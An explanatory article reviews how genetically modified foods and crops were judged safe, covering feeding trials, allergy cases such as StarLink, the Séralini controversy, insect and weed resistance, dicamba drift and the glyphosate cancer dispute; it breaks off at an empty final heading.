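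Fifty years of safe work with K-12 offers almost no help in judging whether a mirror bacterium would be dangerous. The K-12 judgment relied on a weak host that biologists knew very well, on small genetic changes, and on evidence that similar combinations had already occurred in nature. A mirror bacterium would be an entirely new organism with no known natural counterpart, and testing its safety by feeding it to volunteers would be too risky.

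## How were genetically modified foods judged safe to eat, and has the judgment lasted?

Regulators judge a modified food by comparing it with the ordinary version of the same crop and testing whatever differs. The judgment that the modified foods on sale are as safe to eat as ordinary ones has held up so far. After thirty years, nobody has shown that any of them made people ill. The evidence that they don't cause poisoning is strong, and the evidence that they don't cause allergies is fairly good. The evidence against small effects that take decades to appear is much weaker.

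### How a new gene could make food harmful

To modify a crop, scientists attach the gene they want to a promoter, a stretch of DNA that switches the gene on in plant cells. They fire the DNA into the cells on tiny metal particles, or let the tumour-causing bacterium *Agrobacterium* carry it in. Few cells take up the gene, so scientists often add a marker gene for antibiotic resistance and use the antibiotic to kill the cells that lack it. They then grow plants from the surviving cells and cross the best with commercial varieties.

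Almost all the modified crops grown so far are insect-resistant, herbicide-resistant, or both. The insect-resistant ones, called Bt crops, make insect-killing proteins from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*. Herbicide-resistant crops survive a weedkiller, usually glyphosate.

Critics feared that eating such crops could do harm by three routes:

- The new protein might be toxic or cause allergies.
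- The change might disturb the rest of the plant. Inserted DNA can land inside another gene, and a new enzyme can alter the plant's chemistry, so a crop might make more of a toxin it already contains.
- The new gene might pass to gut bacteria, which could make them resistant to an antibiotic.

Gene transfer now looks like the least of these worries. An intact gene would have to survive cooking and digestion, enter a bacterium, join its DNA beside a working promoter, and not slow the bacterium's growth. Trudy Netherwood and colleagues tested the early steps in 2004 by feeding modified soya to volunteers. In people whose small intestine emptied into a bag, a little of the new gene reached the bag, but in people with a complete gut none reached the stools. Bacteria from three of the seven people with a bag carried traces of the gene, apparently from earlier meals, and the amount did not rise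 after the test meal. The National Academies committee found no reproducible case of an engineered plant gene moving into human gut bacteria or human cells. The most common marker gene was already widespread in bacteria, so a rare transfer would add very little.

### Comparing the crop with its parent

Safety assessment starts with substantial equivalence, the practice of comparing a modified food with its conventional counterpart and testing the differences. American regulators had used the term for new medical devices that closely resembled older ones. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, says this comparison is a starting point and can't establish absolute safety.

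A comparison makes sense because ordinary food isn't harmless. Potatoes make glycoalkaloids, which can cause vomiting, and cassava can release cyanide. Conventional breeding sometimes raises levels of these toxins by accident. In the 1980s Sweden banned a conventionally bred potato because it contained too much glycoalkaloid.

Developers grow a modified crop beside a nearly identical unmodified one and measure nutrients and known toxins in both. Dow AgroSciences reported on 62 components of a soybean resistant to two weedkillers and found statistically significant differences in 16. Chance alone would produce about three in that many comparisons, so some of the differences were probably real. Dow considered them harmless because they were small and the values fell within the range for other soybeans.

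This is a reasonable argument, but it depends on a judgment about how much difference matters. In 1999 Erik Millstone and two colleagues objected in *Nature* that nobody had defined how similar a food had to be to count as substantially equivalent. The published ranges also combine results from different laboratories and growing conditions, which makes them wider and easier to fall within.

The comparison can also miss a change in something nobody measured. Plants as a group make more than 200,000 compounds beyond those needed for basic growth, and toxicologists have studied only some of them. Newer methods, which measure thousands of a plant's proteins, small molecules and active genes at once, have revealed unintended changes, especially when scientists alter the plant's own chemistry. For example, when one team blocked production of one of the two main toxic glycoalkaloids in potatoes,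 the other usually increased. But the National Academies committee found that in most of the crops examined, such changes were small compared with the differences between conventional varieties. Adding a Bt protein should disturb a plant's chemistry very little, because the protein doesn't act as an enzyme in the plant.

### Testing the new protein

A new protein is easier to test than an unknown change, because scientists can make it in bulk and feed animals far more of it than any person would eat. Mice that ate 576 milligrams of the Bt protein Cry1F per kilogram of body weight showed no sign of poisoning. The same dose for a 90-kilogram person would be about a quarter of a cup of pure protein. Toxic proteins usually act quickly and at low doses, so the absence of symptoms in a short test at a huge dose is good evidence that a protein isn't toxic.

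Allergies are harder to predict. A person first becomes sensitised to a protein and reacts only when exposed to it again, and no animal test reliably predicts which proteins will sensitise people. Assessors therefore combine several indirect checks:

1. They ask whether the gene comes from a food known to cause allergies.
2. They compare the protein's sequence with those of known allergens. Under the usual Codex rule, a match of more than 35% over 80 amino acids, the units of a protein, counts as a warning.
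3. If either check raises suspicion, they mix the protein with blood serum from people who have the relevant allergy. The serum contains IgE, the type of antibody behind immediate allergic reactions, and if IgE binds to the protein, those people may react to it.
4. They put the protein in simulated stomach fluid, because many food allergens resist digestion.

These checks work best for known dangers. They are much weaker for a completely new allergen, because nobody yet has antibodies to it and some allergens digest quickly. The digestion test also assumes strong stomach acid, which the elderly, infants and people on acid-reducing drugs often lack. In a study of children with acid reflux, those who took such drugs were about 1.7 times as likely to be diagnosed with a food allergy as those who did not. Weak stomach acid matters for ordinary food too, but it makes the digestion test less reassuring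 for a large group of people.

### What a 90-day feeding trial can detect

Researchers feed animals the whole crop to look for effects of unknown changes. In a typical trial, rats eat a diet containing 10–60% modified maize, soya or rice for 90 days, while a control group eats the unmodified version. The researchers compare the two groups' weight, blood and organs.

The main weakness of whole-food trials is that they can't test high doses. Toxicologists can give a rat a hundred times the normal human exposure to a single chemical, but a rat can eat only so much food, so a whole-food trial has little chance of finding a weak toxin.

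The groups are also small, often ten males and ten females. The National Academies committee estimated that researchers in one trial of modified maize could reliably detect a rise in female rats' white blood cells only if it was about 35% or more. It found no justification for treating smaller changes as unimportant, and recommended that researchers decide before each trial how large a difference would matter.

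In one European experiment, researchers engineered rice to make a kidney-bean lectin, a toxic protein, and fed it to rats as 60% of their diet for 90 days. They found no meaningful difference from rats on ordinary rice. When they added extra purified lectin to the food, they saw clear effects on the gut and blood. The lectin in the rice may have been harmless at that dose or in that form, or the trial may have been too insensitive to detect the harm. A clean result in a similar trial of another crop therefore can't rule out a weak toxin.

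A trial can also produce false alarms. If researchers measure 100 unrelated things and the food has no effect, about five will still differ by chance at the usual level of statistical significance. Many trials made false alarms more likely by comparing crops grown in different places, where soil or weather could have caused the differences. The European Union made 90-day trials mandatory in 2013, even though many scientists thought they added little to the chemical and protein tests.

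### Three products that developers withdrew

The Brazil-nut soybean is the clearest success for allergy testing. Soybeans contain little methionine, an amino acid that animals need, so the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred added a gene for a methionine-rich protein from Brazil nuts. Julie Nordlee and colleagues at the University of Nebraska tested the modified soybean in *Identification of a Brazil-nut allergen in transgenic soybeans* (1996). IgE antibodies from eight of nine people allergic to Brazil nuts bound to the new protein. Three people also had skin tests, and all three reacted to the modified soybean but not to the ordinary one.

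Pioneer had paid for the study and dropped the soybean long before any reached the market, according to TIEE, a teaching journal of the Ecological Society of America. The company had intended the soybean for animal feed, but nobody could guarantee that it would stay out of human food. The case shows that genetic engineering can move an allergen into a food that people with the allergy would think was safe, and that testing can catch the allergen when the gene comes from a known allergen and the developer looks for it.

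The Australian pea is a less clear case. Scientists at CSIRO, the Australian government's research agency, gave peas a bean gene for a protein that stops weevils digesting starch. The peas were 99.5% resistant to weevils in field trials. But in *Transgenic Expression of Bean alpha-Amylase Inhibitor in Peas*, Prescott, Campbell and colleagues reported that mice fed the peas developed immune reactions that the original bean protein did not cause. The pea seemed to have attached sugars to the protein differently than the bean does, changing the protein's shape. According to CSIRO's *Risk assessment of GM field peas* (2015), the raw peas also had slight negative effects on pigs and chickens. CSIRO ended the project in 2005.

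*Genetically Modified α-Amylase Inhibitor Peas Are Not Specifically Allergenic in Mice* (Lee, Reiner and colleagues, 2013) later cast doubt on the finding. The researchers fed groups of eight mice modified peas, ordinary peas or beans, and found antibodies against the bean protein in all of them. Mice fed ordinary peas had these antibodies because their antibodies to a related pea protein also bound to the bean protein. The modified peas were no more allergenic than the beans. Two of the scientists who made the peas had worked on both studies, but a different laboratory, in Vienna, ran the new mouse tests.

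CSIRO may therefore have abandoned a harmless crop. The decision was still sensible given the evidence CSIRO had in 2005, and it shows that developers don't always explain away an unwelcome result. The case is less reassuring about the official system, because the standard allergy assessment does not require mouse tests like these. If the first result had been right, a developer who did only the required tests might have missed the danger.

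The safety testing of StarLink maize worked, but the controls on its use failed. StarLink contained Cry9C, a Bt protein that resisted digestion and shared other properties with known allergens, so in 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) licensed it only for animal feed and industrial use. Farmers planted it on less than half a per cent of the American maize area, but the grain trade routinely mixes maize after harvest. In September 2000 a laboratory hired by campaign groups found StarLink's DNA in taco shells.

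After the news came out, people began reporting illnesses. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main American public health agency, looked into 51 reports in its *Investigation of Human Health Effects* (2001). In 28 of them, the symptoms fitted an allergic reaction. Seventeen of these people gave blood, and none had detectable IgE against Cry9C. The same method did detect IgE in people with allergies to cats, grass or peanuts. But the investigators had no blood from anyone known to be allergic to Cry9C, so they couldn't confirm that the test would detect such an allergy, and they did not completely rule one out.

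The manufacturer and the government bought up the StarLink crop, CBS News reported. The FDA, the American food regulator, later cited more than 4 million tests over seven years for Cry9C, the insecticidal protein in StarLink corn. By 2006, according to the EPA, 99.99% of more than 412 million bushels had tested negative. EPA (2008) concluded that further testing would not protect anyone's health.

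The original allergy assessment correctly identified a reason for caution, but the restriction to animal feed failed. American regulators no longer approve Bt crops for feed alone. They were probably lucky that their first serious failure of this kind involved a protein that was never proven to have harmed anyone. Without the campaigners' test, StarLink might have stayed in human food much longer.

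### What the National Academies found in 2016

The National Academies' finding of no higher risk applied only to foods then on the market, mainly maize and soya with the Bt and herbicide-resistance traits. When they announced the report in May 2016, they acknowledged that subtle or long-term effects are inherently hard to detect and that no long-term study of human populations had directly examined the health effects of eating modified food.

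The committee compared disease rates in North America, where people had eaten genetically modified food since 1996, with rates in Britain and western Europe, where people ate much less of it.

| Condition | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | New cases in the US and UK, 1975–2011 | Some types rose and others fell, with no obvious change after 1996 and no obvious difference between the countries |
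| Breast and cervical cancer | North America and western Europe, 1980–2010 | Breast cancer rose similarly in both, and cervical cancer rose in neither |
| Coeliac disease | One Minnesota county and the UK | Rose in both, starting before 1996 |
| Food allergy | Reports for US children, UK hospital admissions | Rose at roughly the same rate, though the measures differ |
| Autism | Diagnoses in the US and UK | Rose steeply in both from the early 1990s |

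These comparisons are good evidence that modified food didn't cause the large rise in allergies or autism, but they can't rule out a small effect. About 40% of Americans develop cancer at some point. If modified food raised that to 41%, more than 3 million Americans now alive would get cancer because of it. The difference would still be very hard to see in national graphs, which also reflect changes in smoking, screening and age. Cancer can also take decades to develop, and the data ended only 15 years after the first large harvests.

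The case against a small effect relies more on what is known about the food. Its new proteins mostly break down during digestion, its composition is very similar to ordinary food's, and nobody has found a convincing way for it to cause disease that develops slowly. Regulators assess any new weedkiller residue separately, under pesticide law.

The committee also used data on American livestock from 1983 to 2011, during which farmers moved almost entirely to modified feed. The animals' health and growth did not worsen. Claire Robinson, who writes for the campaign group GMWatch, objected that nearly 95% of these animals were broiler chickens slaughtered at about seven weeks. The data mostly covered growth and deaths rather than disease, and antibiotics or better farming could have hidden a problem. She is right that such data reveal little about long-term health, but they are still useful evidence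 against serious short-term poisoning, which farmers with thousands of animals would probably have noticed.

Robinson also accused the committee of a double standard. The committee pointed out that many animal studies used poorly matched crops, but it discounted the ones that found harm and accepted the ones that didn't. There is some reason to treat the two differently. A poorly matched crop can easily create a difference between groups, but it can hide a real effect only if it pushes the results in the opposite direction by about the same amount. However, small groups can easily hide real effects, which weakens the reassuring studies. The committee said this too, though the newspaper headlines declaring modified food safe mostly left it out.

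### Pusztai's potatoes and Séralini's rats

The first famous claim of harm came from Arpad Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Scotland. In August 1998 he said on British television that modified potatoes had stunted rats' growth and weakened their immune systems. The potatoes made a snowdrop lectin that kills insects. The institute suspended him, and the Royal Society, Britain's science academy, later criticised the design and analysis of his experiments.

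Pusztai and the pathologist Stanley Ewen published some of the results in *The Lancet* in 1999. For ten days, groups of six rats had eaten modified potatoes, ordinary potatoes, or ordinary potatoes with added lectin. Adding lectin was a good idea because it could separate the lectin's effect from any effect of the modification. Ewen and Pusztai reported changes in the gut lining that the lectin alone did not seem to explain, and suggested that the modification might have caused them.

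But the potatoes also differed in composition, a diet of mostly potato is low in protein, and raw potato is hard for rats to digest. With six rats per group, nobody could tell whether the modification, the diet or chance had caused the changes. No company ever sold these potatoes, so even a confirmed result would have applied directly only to a discarded experimental crop. The institute's treatment of Pusztai did more lasting damage, because it convinced many people that scientists who found problems would lose their jobs.

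The French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini and colleagues caused a greater stir in September 2012 with a two-year study in *Food and Chemical Toxicology*. They tested NK603, a maize that resists glyphosate, and Roundup, a weedkiller that contains it. They divided 200 rats into ten groups of ten for each sex. Only one group of each sex was a control, and the others ate the maize, drank water containing Roundup, or both. The team reported liver and kidney damage, more tumours and earlier deaths in the treated rats. Photographs of rats with huge tumours appeared around the world.

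The rats were Sprague-Dawleys, a common laboratory strain that often develops tumours in old age without any treatment. This matters much more in a two-year trial than in a 90-day one, which ends before most tumours appear. If 60% of the rats would get tumours whatever they ate, a control group of ten would have four or fewer rats with tumours about one time in six. In those cases, most of the nine treated groups would look worse than the control group.

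The death rates have the same problem. Two of the ten control females died early, compared with seven of ten in the worst treated group. If the treatment did nothing, a difference at least this large would occur about 7% of the time under a standard two-sided test, even without adjusting for the choice of the worst of nine treated groups. The harm also didn't rise steadily with the dose. Séralini's team suggested that a low dose might be enough to trigger the full effect, but chance would produce much the same pattern.

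The journal retracted the paper in November 2013. Its editor found no fraud but said the results were inconclusive, and another journal republished the paper in 2014. Robinson argues that critics attacked it as a cancer study when it was a study of long-term toxicity, and that the National Academies committee concentrated on the tumours and ignored the liver and kidney findings. She also points out that the journal that retracted the paper had recently appointed to its editorial board a scientist with links to Monsanto, which made NK603 and Roundup.

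The objection to the retraction is fair, since many published studies are inconclusive and journals rarely retract them for that reason. But the liver and kidney results came from the same small groups, and neither retracting the paper nor republishing it made them more reliable, so the best response was to run a larger study.

### The larger European trials

Public funders paid for three projects that did so. All of them used Wistar rats, which were better suited to long trials.

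The European Union's GRACE project tested MON810, a Bt maize, in two 90-day feeding trials and a one-year trial, with maize making up as much as a third of the diet. Some measurements differed between groups, but the researchers found no adverse effects from the modified maize. They concluded that a 90-day trial is worth running only if earlier tests have given a specific reason for one.

G-TwYST, also funded by the EU, came closest to repeating Séralini's work. Pablo Steinberg and colleagues published its results in 2019. They fed rats NK603 maize, either unsprayed or sprayed with Roundup while it grew, at 11% or 33% of the diet for two years. The cancer part used 50 males and 50 females per group, while Séralini had used ten of each. They also ran two 90-day trials, one with maize at up to half of the diet. They found no harm from the maize, sprayed or unsprayed.

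In the French project GMO90+, Xavier Coumoul and colleagues tested whether more sensitive methods would find early signs of damage that ordinary trials miss. They fed rats MON810 or NK603 for six months. Besides running the usual tests, they measured many small molecules in the blood and urine, and gene activity in the liver and kidneys. They found few differences linked to the modification and none that looked harmful.

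The larger groups made smaller effects detectable. If 20% of untreated rats get a certain tumour, an experiment with ten rats per group would reliably detect an increase only if the rate reached about 80% in treated rats, by a standard approximation. With 50 per group, the rate would have to reach only about 46%. So G-TwYST should have detected an effect as large as the one people inferred from Séralini's photographs, but it could easily have missed an increase from 20% to 25%.

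It also didn't repeat the part where rats drank Roundup, so it doesn't settle whether the weedkiller itself is harmful. A critic could also say that a different strain of rat might respond differently. But Séralini's claim that NK603 causes severe disease now rests on a small study with one control group of each sex, and a much larger study found no such effect.

### Do scientists agree?

In 2015, the Pew Research Center reported that 88% of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science considered modified foods generally safe to eat, compared with 37% of American adults. The same year, the ecologist Angelika Hilbeck and colleagues published *No scientific consensus on GMO safety*, a statement signed by about 300 researchers. They wrote that the evidence was too scarce and contradictory to support a general claim that modified foods were safe or dangerous, and that nobody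 had studied the health of people who ate them.

Sheldon Krimsky, who had sat on the Cambridge review board in the 1970s, made a similar case in *An Illusory Consensus behind GMO Health Assessment* (2015). He listed 26 animal studies that reported harm or raised doubts, and argued that supporters of the technology dismissed such studies too quickly and treated their authors badly.

One reply is that, because each study made many measurements, about 26 studies would be expected to show worrying results even if the food did nothing. Alexander Panchin and Alexander Tuzhikov reanalysed several well-known studies and found no evidence of harm after correcting for the number of measurements. Robinson correctly objects that the strictest version of this correction also hides real effects, but she wrongly accuses the National Academies of endorsing it. Their committee said that a stringent correction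 was not called for and recommended repeating doubtful experiments instead. GRACE and G-TwYST are therefore a better answer to Krimsky than any reanalysis of the older studies.

Krimsky's criticism of industry was better supported. Companies usually test their own crops and send the results to regulators, and outsiders often can't see the raw data. Johan Diels and colleagues examined 94 studies in 2011 and found that favourable results had no clear link to industry funding but a strong link to having an author who worked for a company with an interest in the crop. That could be due to bias, or to companies publishing mostly on crops they have already screened. The publicly funded trials reduce the problem for MON810 and NK603, but most approved crops have had no comparable independent test.

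The lack of follow-up on consumers is an even better objection. In 2004, a committee of the Academies recommended monitoring for allergies after approval, but the 2016 committee found that nobody had taken any steps towards it. Americans had no compulsory national labels for modified food until 2022, so even people who wanted to avoid it often couldn't tell whether they had eaten it. Monitoring would be difficult, because people eat maize and soya in many products and most foods have no single illness to watch for. But the fact that nobody has found harm would be stronger evidence of safety if more people had looked. The review *Allergic sensitization* says that, more than 16 years after the first approvals, the Brazil-nut soybean was the only potential product shown to pose a real risk of food allergy. That is encouraging, though it partly reflects how few new proteins people have eaten.

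The argument over consensus is partly about which claim scientists are said to agree on. They broadly agree that the modified maize and soya on sale are as safe to eat as the ordinary kind. Nobody can guarantee in advance that every future crop will be safe, because each new gene could cause a different problem. Hilbeck and colleagues were right to reject a blanket assurance, but much of their statement disputed a broader claim than the one the National Academies made the following year.

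### New techniques and new law

Newer crops vary more than those in the 2016 report. Argentina has grown wheat with a sunflower gene for drought tolerance, and Americans can buy purple tomatoes with genes from snapdragons. We can learn little about either from thirty years of Bt maize and herbicide-resistant soya, so each needs its own assessment.

Gene editing raises a harder question for regulators because it can change a few letters of a plant's own DNA without adding a foreign gene, and the result may be indistinguishable from a natural mutation. The National Academies recommended that regulators decide what to test based on how new and potentially hazardous a plant's characteristics are, rather than how breeders made it. England has moved in that direction, and since November 2025 it has had separate, lighter rules for plants whose changes could have come about through conventional breeding.

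The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that gene-edited plants fall under the same law as other genetically modified organisms. The European Commission proposed looser rules in 2023, and negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament reached a provisional agreement in December 2025. The agreement divides plants made with new genomic techniques into two categories. Category 1 plants have a limited number of changes that could also occur naturally or through conventional breeding. Once officials confirm this, the plants are exempt from the risk assessment required for other modified crops, and only their seeds need a label. Plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or make known insecticides cannot qualify for Category 1. The rest fall into Category 2 and remain under the stricter law. The new rules apply only two years after they enter into force, so gene-edited crops still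 need full authorisation in 2026.

French and European experts disagreed over the science behind the first category. ANSES, the French food safety agency, argued in late 2023 that the number of genetic changes is a poor guide to risk, since one small change can matter more than many others. The European Food Safety Authority replied in 2024 that the limits were justified because they were meant to identify plants equivalent to conventional ones, not to measure risk, which can be true even if ANSES is right.

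Legal rulings elsewhere have differed on whether to require more evidence before people use modified crops or before governments restrict them. In April 2024 a Philippine appeals court halted the growing of Golden Rice, a rice modified to supply vitamin A, and of a Bt aubergine, citing a lack of scientific certainty about their safety. In December that year a trade panel ruled against Mexico's restrictions on modified maize in food because Mexico had not based them on a proper risk assessment. Neither decision was based on a new finding of harm.

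## Did assurances about the environmental effects of modified crops hold up as well?

Only some of them did. Bt maize pollen turned out to be a minor threat to monarch butterflies. But Monsanto scientists who thought weeds were unlikely to evolve resistance to glyphosate were wrong. Farmers then turned to another weedkiller, which damaged their neighbours' crops. Whether glyphosate causes cancer in the people who spray it is still in dispute.

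The National Academies committee that found modified food as safe to eat as ordinary food also reviewed the crops' environmental effects. It found no conclusive evidence that the crops had caused environmental problems, though it warned that long-term changes are often too complex for firm conclusions. Farms that grew the crops had no less variety of plants and insects overall, and Bt crops sometimes increased the variety of insects. Genes from modified crops had spread to wild relatives, but the committee knew of no case in which this had harmed the environment. It was much more worried about resistant insects and weeds, which it called a major agricultural problem.

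### Monarch butterflies

Monarch caterpillars eat only milkweed, which often grows in and around maize fields, where maize pollen blows onto its leaves. Much modified maize contains Bt proteins, which kill caterpillars. In May 1999 John Losey and two colleagues at Cornell University reported in *Nature* that 44% of monarch caterpillars died within four days on milkweed leaves dusted with pollen from Bt maize. None died on leaves with ordinary pollen or no pollen.

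The experiment showed that the pollen could kill monarchs, but not how many it would kill on farms. Losey's team had judged by eye how much pollen to apply to match leaves from maize fields.

In six papers published in 2001, American and Canadian researchers measured how toxic Bt maize pollen was to caterpillars and how much of it they were exposed to. Pollen from the two most common types had no obvious short-term effect below about 1,000 grains per square centimetre. Milkweed leaves carried an average of about 170 grains per square centimetre inside maize fields and about 14 two metres outside them. An older type called Event 176 harmed caterpillars at around 10 grains per square centimetre, but it made up less than 2% of American maize and soon left the market. Maize also sheds pollen for only a week or two, so many caterpillars never encounter it.

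Short tests can miss the effects of longer exposure. In 2004 Galen Dively and colleagues reported that when monarch caterpillars were continuously exposed to natural amounts of Bt pollen, about 24% fewer reached adulthood. After allowing for how few caterpillars would be exposed like this, they estimated about 0.6% extra deaths. The effect is real but small, since most monarch caterpillars die young anyway.

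Herbicide-resistant crops may have done monarchs much more harm. Milkweed used to survive between the rows of maize and soya, but the resistant crops let farmers spray glyphosate over the growing crop, which killed the milkweed. John Pleasants and Karen Oberhauser, who had both worked on the 2001 pollen studies, estimated that the American Midwest lost 58% of its milkweed between 1999 and 2010, and that the number of monarchs it produced fell by 81%. Other researchers attribute the decline more to bad weather, lost winter habitat or deaths during migration. The assurance about pollen held up, but that doesn't mean modified crops are harmless to monarchs.

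### How refuges slow down resistant insects

Entomologists expected insects to evolve resistance to Bt crops, so the assurance was only that farmers could delay it. American regulators required farmers to plant refuges, areas of the non-Bt crop where susceptible insects can survive.

Tabashnik (2025), an entomologist at the University of Arizona, explains the strategy with a simple case in which the crop makes one Bt protein and resistance depends on one gene. The gene has two versions, r for resistant and s for susceptible, and each insect inherits one copy from each parent. If the crop makes enough of the protein, only rr insects survive on it.

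Suppose 1 in 1,000 copies of the gene is r. Among 100 million insects on the Bt crop, about 100 will be rr. What follows depends on the refuge and the dose:

- **No refuge.** The 100 survivors mate with each other, and all their offspring are resistant.
- **A refuge with 10 million insects.** Nearly all the survivors mate with susceptible insects, and their rs offspring die on the Bt crop. The share of r rises only from 0.1% to 0.101% in a generation.
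- **The same refuge, but a dose so weak that half the rs insects survive.** About 100,000 of them join the 100 rr survivors, and the share of r jumps to about 0.6%.

A crop that makes two Bt proteins can delay resistance further, because an insect resistant to one usually still dies from the other. *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Transgenic Bt Crops*, a 2023 review, adds that a large enough refuge can make up for some weaknesses, such as a low dose.

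*Global Patterns of Resistance to Bt Crops Highlighting Pink Bollworm* (Tabashnik and Carrière, 2019) compares how the pink bollworm, a caterpillar that attacks cotton, responded to Bt cotton in different countries. In India, few farmers planted refuges, and the insect evolved resistance first to cotton with one Bt protein and then to cotton with two. Many Chinese farmers planted cheap second-generation hybrid seed, about a quarter of which lacked the Bt gene, so they had refuges without intending to, and resistance stayed low. American farmers planted refuges, and the government declared the pest eradicated from the country's cotton in 2018. *Insect resistance to transgenic crops* notes that the American programme also released huge numbers of sterile moths, so refuges alone don't explain the eradication.

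Following the official rules did not always prevent resistance. Maize that makes a Bt protein against the western corn rootworm, a beetle, never produced a high dose of it. In 2002 most members of an EPA advisory panel recommended refuges as large as half the crop, but the agency required only 20%. By 2009 some Iowa fields had resistant rootworms.

Tabashnik and his colleagues count each combination of pest species, Bt protein and country as a separate case. *Surge in insect resistance to transgenic crops and prospects for sustainability* (Tabashnik and Carrière) defines resistance as practical when more than half of the insects in a population are resistant and the crop works less well in the field. There were 3 cases of practical resistance in 2005, 16 in 2016 and 26 in *Global perspectives on field-evolved resistance to transgenic Bt crops* (Tabashnik, Carrière and colleagues, 2023). By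 August 2024, Tabashnik had counted 30 among the 80 cases studied, involving nine moth species and two beetle species in seven countries.

Part of the increase comes from farmers growing more kinds of Bt crops for longer, and the count doesn't measure how much land is affected. The National Academies found that damaging resistance had evolved in places where farmers planted Bt crops without following the strategy. On the whole, the judgment that refuges would delay resistance held up where farmers planted large enough refuges.

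### Weeds that glyphosate no longer kills

In 1997 Laura Bradshaw and three colleagues at Monsanto argued in the journal *Weed Technology* that weeds were unlikely to evolve resistance to the herbicide glyphosate. They had some good reasons. Farmers had used glyphosate for more than twenty years with almost no sign of resistance. It blocks an enzyme that plants need to make certain amino acids, and mutations that stop glyphosate from binding to the enzyme tend to make the enzyme work badly. Monsanto had needed a bacterial gene and years of work to produce resistant soya, and the four scientists doubted that such complicated changes would occur naturally.

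Australian scientists had already found evidence against that conclusion in 1996, when they discovered glyphosate-resistant ryegrass. Resistant horseweed appeared in Delaware in 2000, in soya fields where farmers had relied on glyphosate alone for three years. More than 50 weed species have since evolved resistance somewhere in the world.

The twenty-year record was a poor guide because the new crops changed how farmers used glyphosate. Before, they had mostly sprayed it when no crop was growing and used other herbicides during the season. With resistant crops, they could spray it on the same fields several times a year and use little else. A large Palmer amaranth, one of the worst weeds in American cotton, can produce several hundred thousand seeds. Even if only one seed in a billion carried a mutation that helped it survive glyphosate, a few thousand large plants would be enough to produce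 such a seed.

The argument about the enzyme failed for a different reason. Some resistant Palmer amaranth plants carry more than a hundred copies of the ordinary gene for it, and make more of the enzyme than a normal dose of glyphosate can block. Monsanto's scientists had good evidence that weeds were unlikely to become resistant by repeating the company's own work on the enzyme, but these plants became resistant in another way.

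Genetic engineering was not essential to any of this. Ryegrass evolved resistance without it, and the National Academies expected a conventionally bred herbicide-resistant crop to bring similar risks. But modified crops made it practical to rely on one weedkiller over an enormous area, which made the problem much worse.

### Dicamba and the neighbours' crops

Monsanto next responded with soya and cotton that also tolerate dicamba, an older weedkiller. Dicamba can evaporate from a sprayed field for days and drift onto other farms, and ordinary soya is very sensitive to it. The makers sold new versions designed to evaporate less, which the EPA approved for spraying over growing crops from late 2016. In 2017 state officials investigated about 2,700 complaints of damage. Kevin Bradley, a weed scientist at the University of Missouri, estimated that dicamba had injured about 1.5 million hectares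 of soya that year.

Federal courts twice cancelled the approvals for spraying dicamba over crops, in 2020 and 2024. The National Agricultural Law Center lists both 2024 and 2025 as seasons without approval, but farmers could use up existing stocks in 2024. As a result, 2025 was the first season since 2017 in which nobody sprayed dicamba over crops, according to Agri-Pulse's *EPA approves over the top use of dicamba for two years*.

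In February 2026 EPA again approved three dicamba products, but only for the 2026 and 2027 seasons. It halved the yearly limit to one pound per acre and banned spraying from aircraft, on days that reach 95°F (35°C), or within 240 feet of a field's downwind edge. Farmers may spray only when the wind is 3 to 10 miles an hour. In its explanation of the decision, *Registration of Dicamba for Use on Dicamba-Tolerant Crops*, the agency admits that past use "caused environmental damage" but finds no unreasonable risk if farmers follow the label.

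This new assurance depends on farmers following many rules during a busy season. Inside Retail's *How has the US changed course on pesticides?* reports that the Center for Biological Diversity, a conservation group that opposes the herbicide, thinks the rules will be ineffective and hard to enforce. The EPA plans to review the damage reports after two seasons, so it is too early to say who is right.

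### Does glyphosate cause cancer?

This question is about a herbicide rather than modified food. Glyphosate went on sale in the 1970s, two decades before the resistant crops, and farmers also spray it on unmodified crops. Most of the people suing over it used it on lawns and gardens, according to Hindustan Times' *Bayer Clears Major Roundup Hurdle, but a New Study Raises Cancer Link*. If glyphosate causes cancer, that doesn't make a Bt crop that nobody sprays with it any more dangerous. But resistant crops greatly increased its use, and American farmers now spray roughly 300 million pounds (136,000 tonnes) a year on their crops.

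In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". It found limited evidence that glyphosate causes cancer in people and sufficient evidence that it does in laboratory animals. The EPA has repeatedly concluded that glyphosate is not likely to cause cancer in people, and European regulators have also declined to classify it as a carcinogen.

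IARC and the regulators disagreed partly because they asked different questions. IARC asks whether a substance can cause cancer at some dose, while regulators also ask whether it does so at the doses people receive. This doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because the EPA and the European agencies also disagreed with IARC about the basic hazard. They used different evidence too, with IARC relying on published studies and regulators giving a lot of weight to unpublished company tests.

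Studies of people have had conflicting results. A study of more than 54,000 American pesticide applicators, published in 2018, found no link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, the blood cancer most often blamed on it. The next year another team combined that study with five others and found a 41% higher risk among the most heavily exposed people. If that figure is right and glyphosate is the cause, their lifetime risk would rise from about 2% to 2.8%. An increase that size matters to a farm worker, but it's very hard to separate from chance and from the effects of other chemicals.

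### The retracted safety review

In late 2025 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* retracted a 2000 review by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, which had concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. Other authors had cited it more than 1,200 times. The editor's reasons, which the nutrition scholar Nestle (2026) reproduces, included possible undisclosed payments from Monsanto and uncertainty about which parts the company's employees had written. Lawsuits had revealed a 2015 email in which a Monsanto scientist recalled that the company had written the review and the named authors had edited and signed it.

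In retracting the review, the editor took no position on whether glyphosate causes cancer. In *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (2026), Borgert, Abdollahi and 64 other scientists still asked for the retraction to be reversed. They argue that the editor identified no scientific error, that an inquiry at Williams's medical college found no support for the ghostwriting claim, and that the studies the editor criticised the review for omitting belonged to Monsanto's competitors. Later reviewers saw those studies and reached conclusions similar to the review's.

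Their last point is the strongest, because a conclusion can be right no matter who wrote it. But Williams led one of the later reviews they cite, and Helmut Greim, who signed their appeal, led another. The regulators' own assessments are more independent, though they also draw heavily on company data. The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025) reports that the EPA says its new assessment will not rely on the retracted review.

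### Where the dispute stood in November 2026

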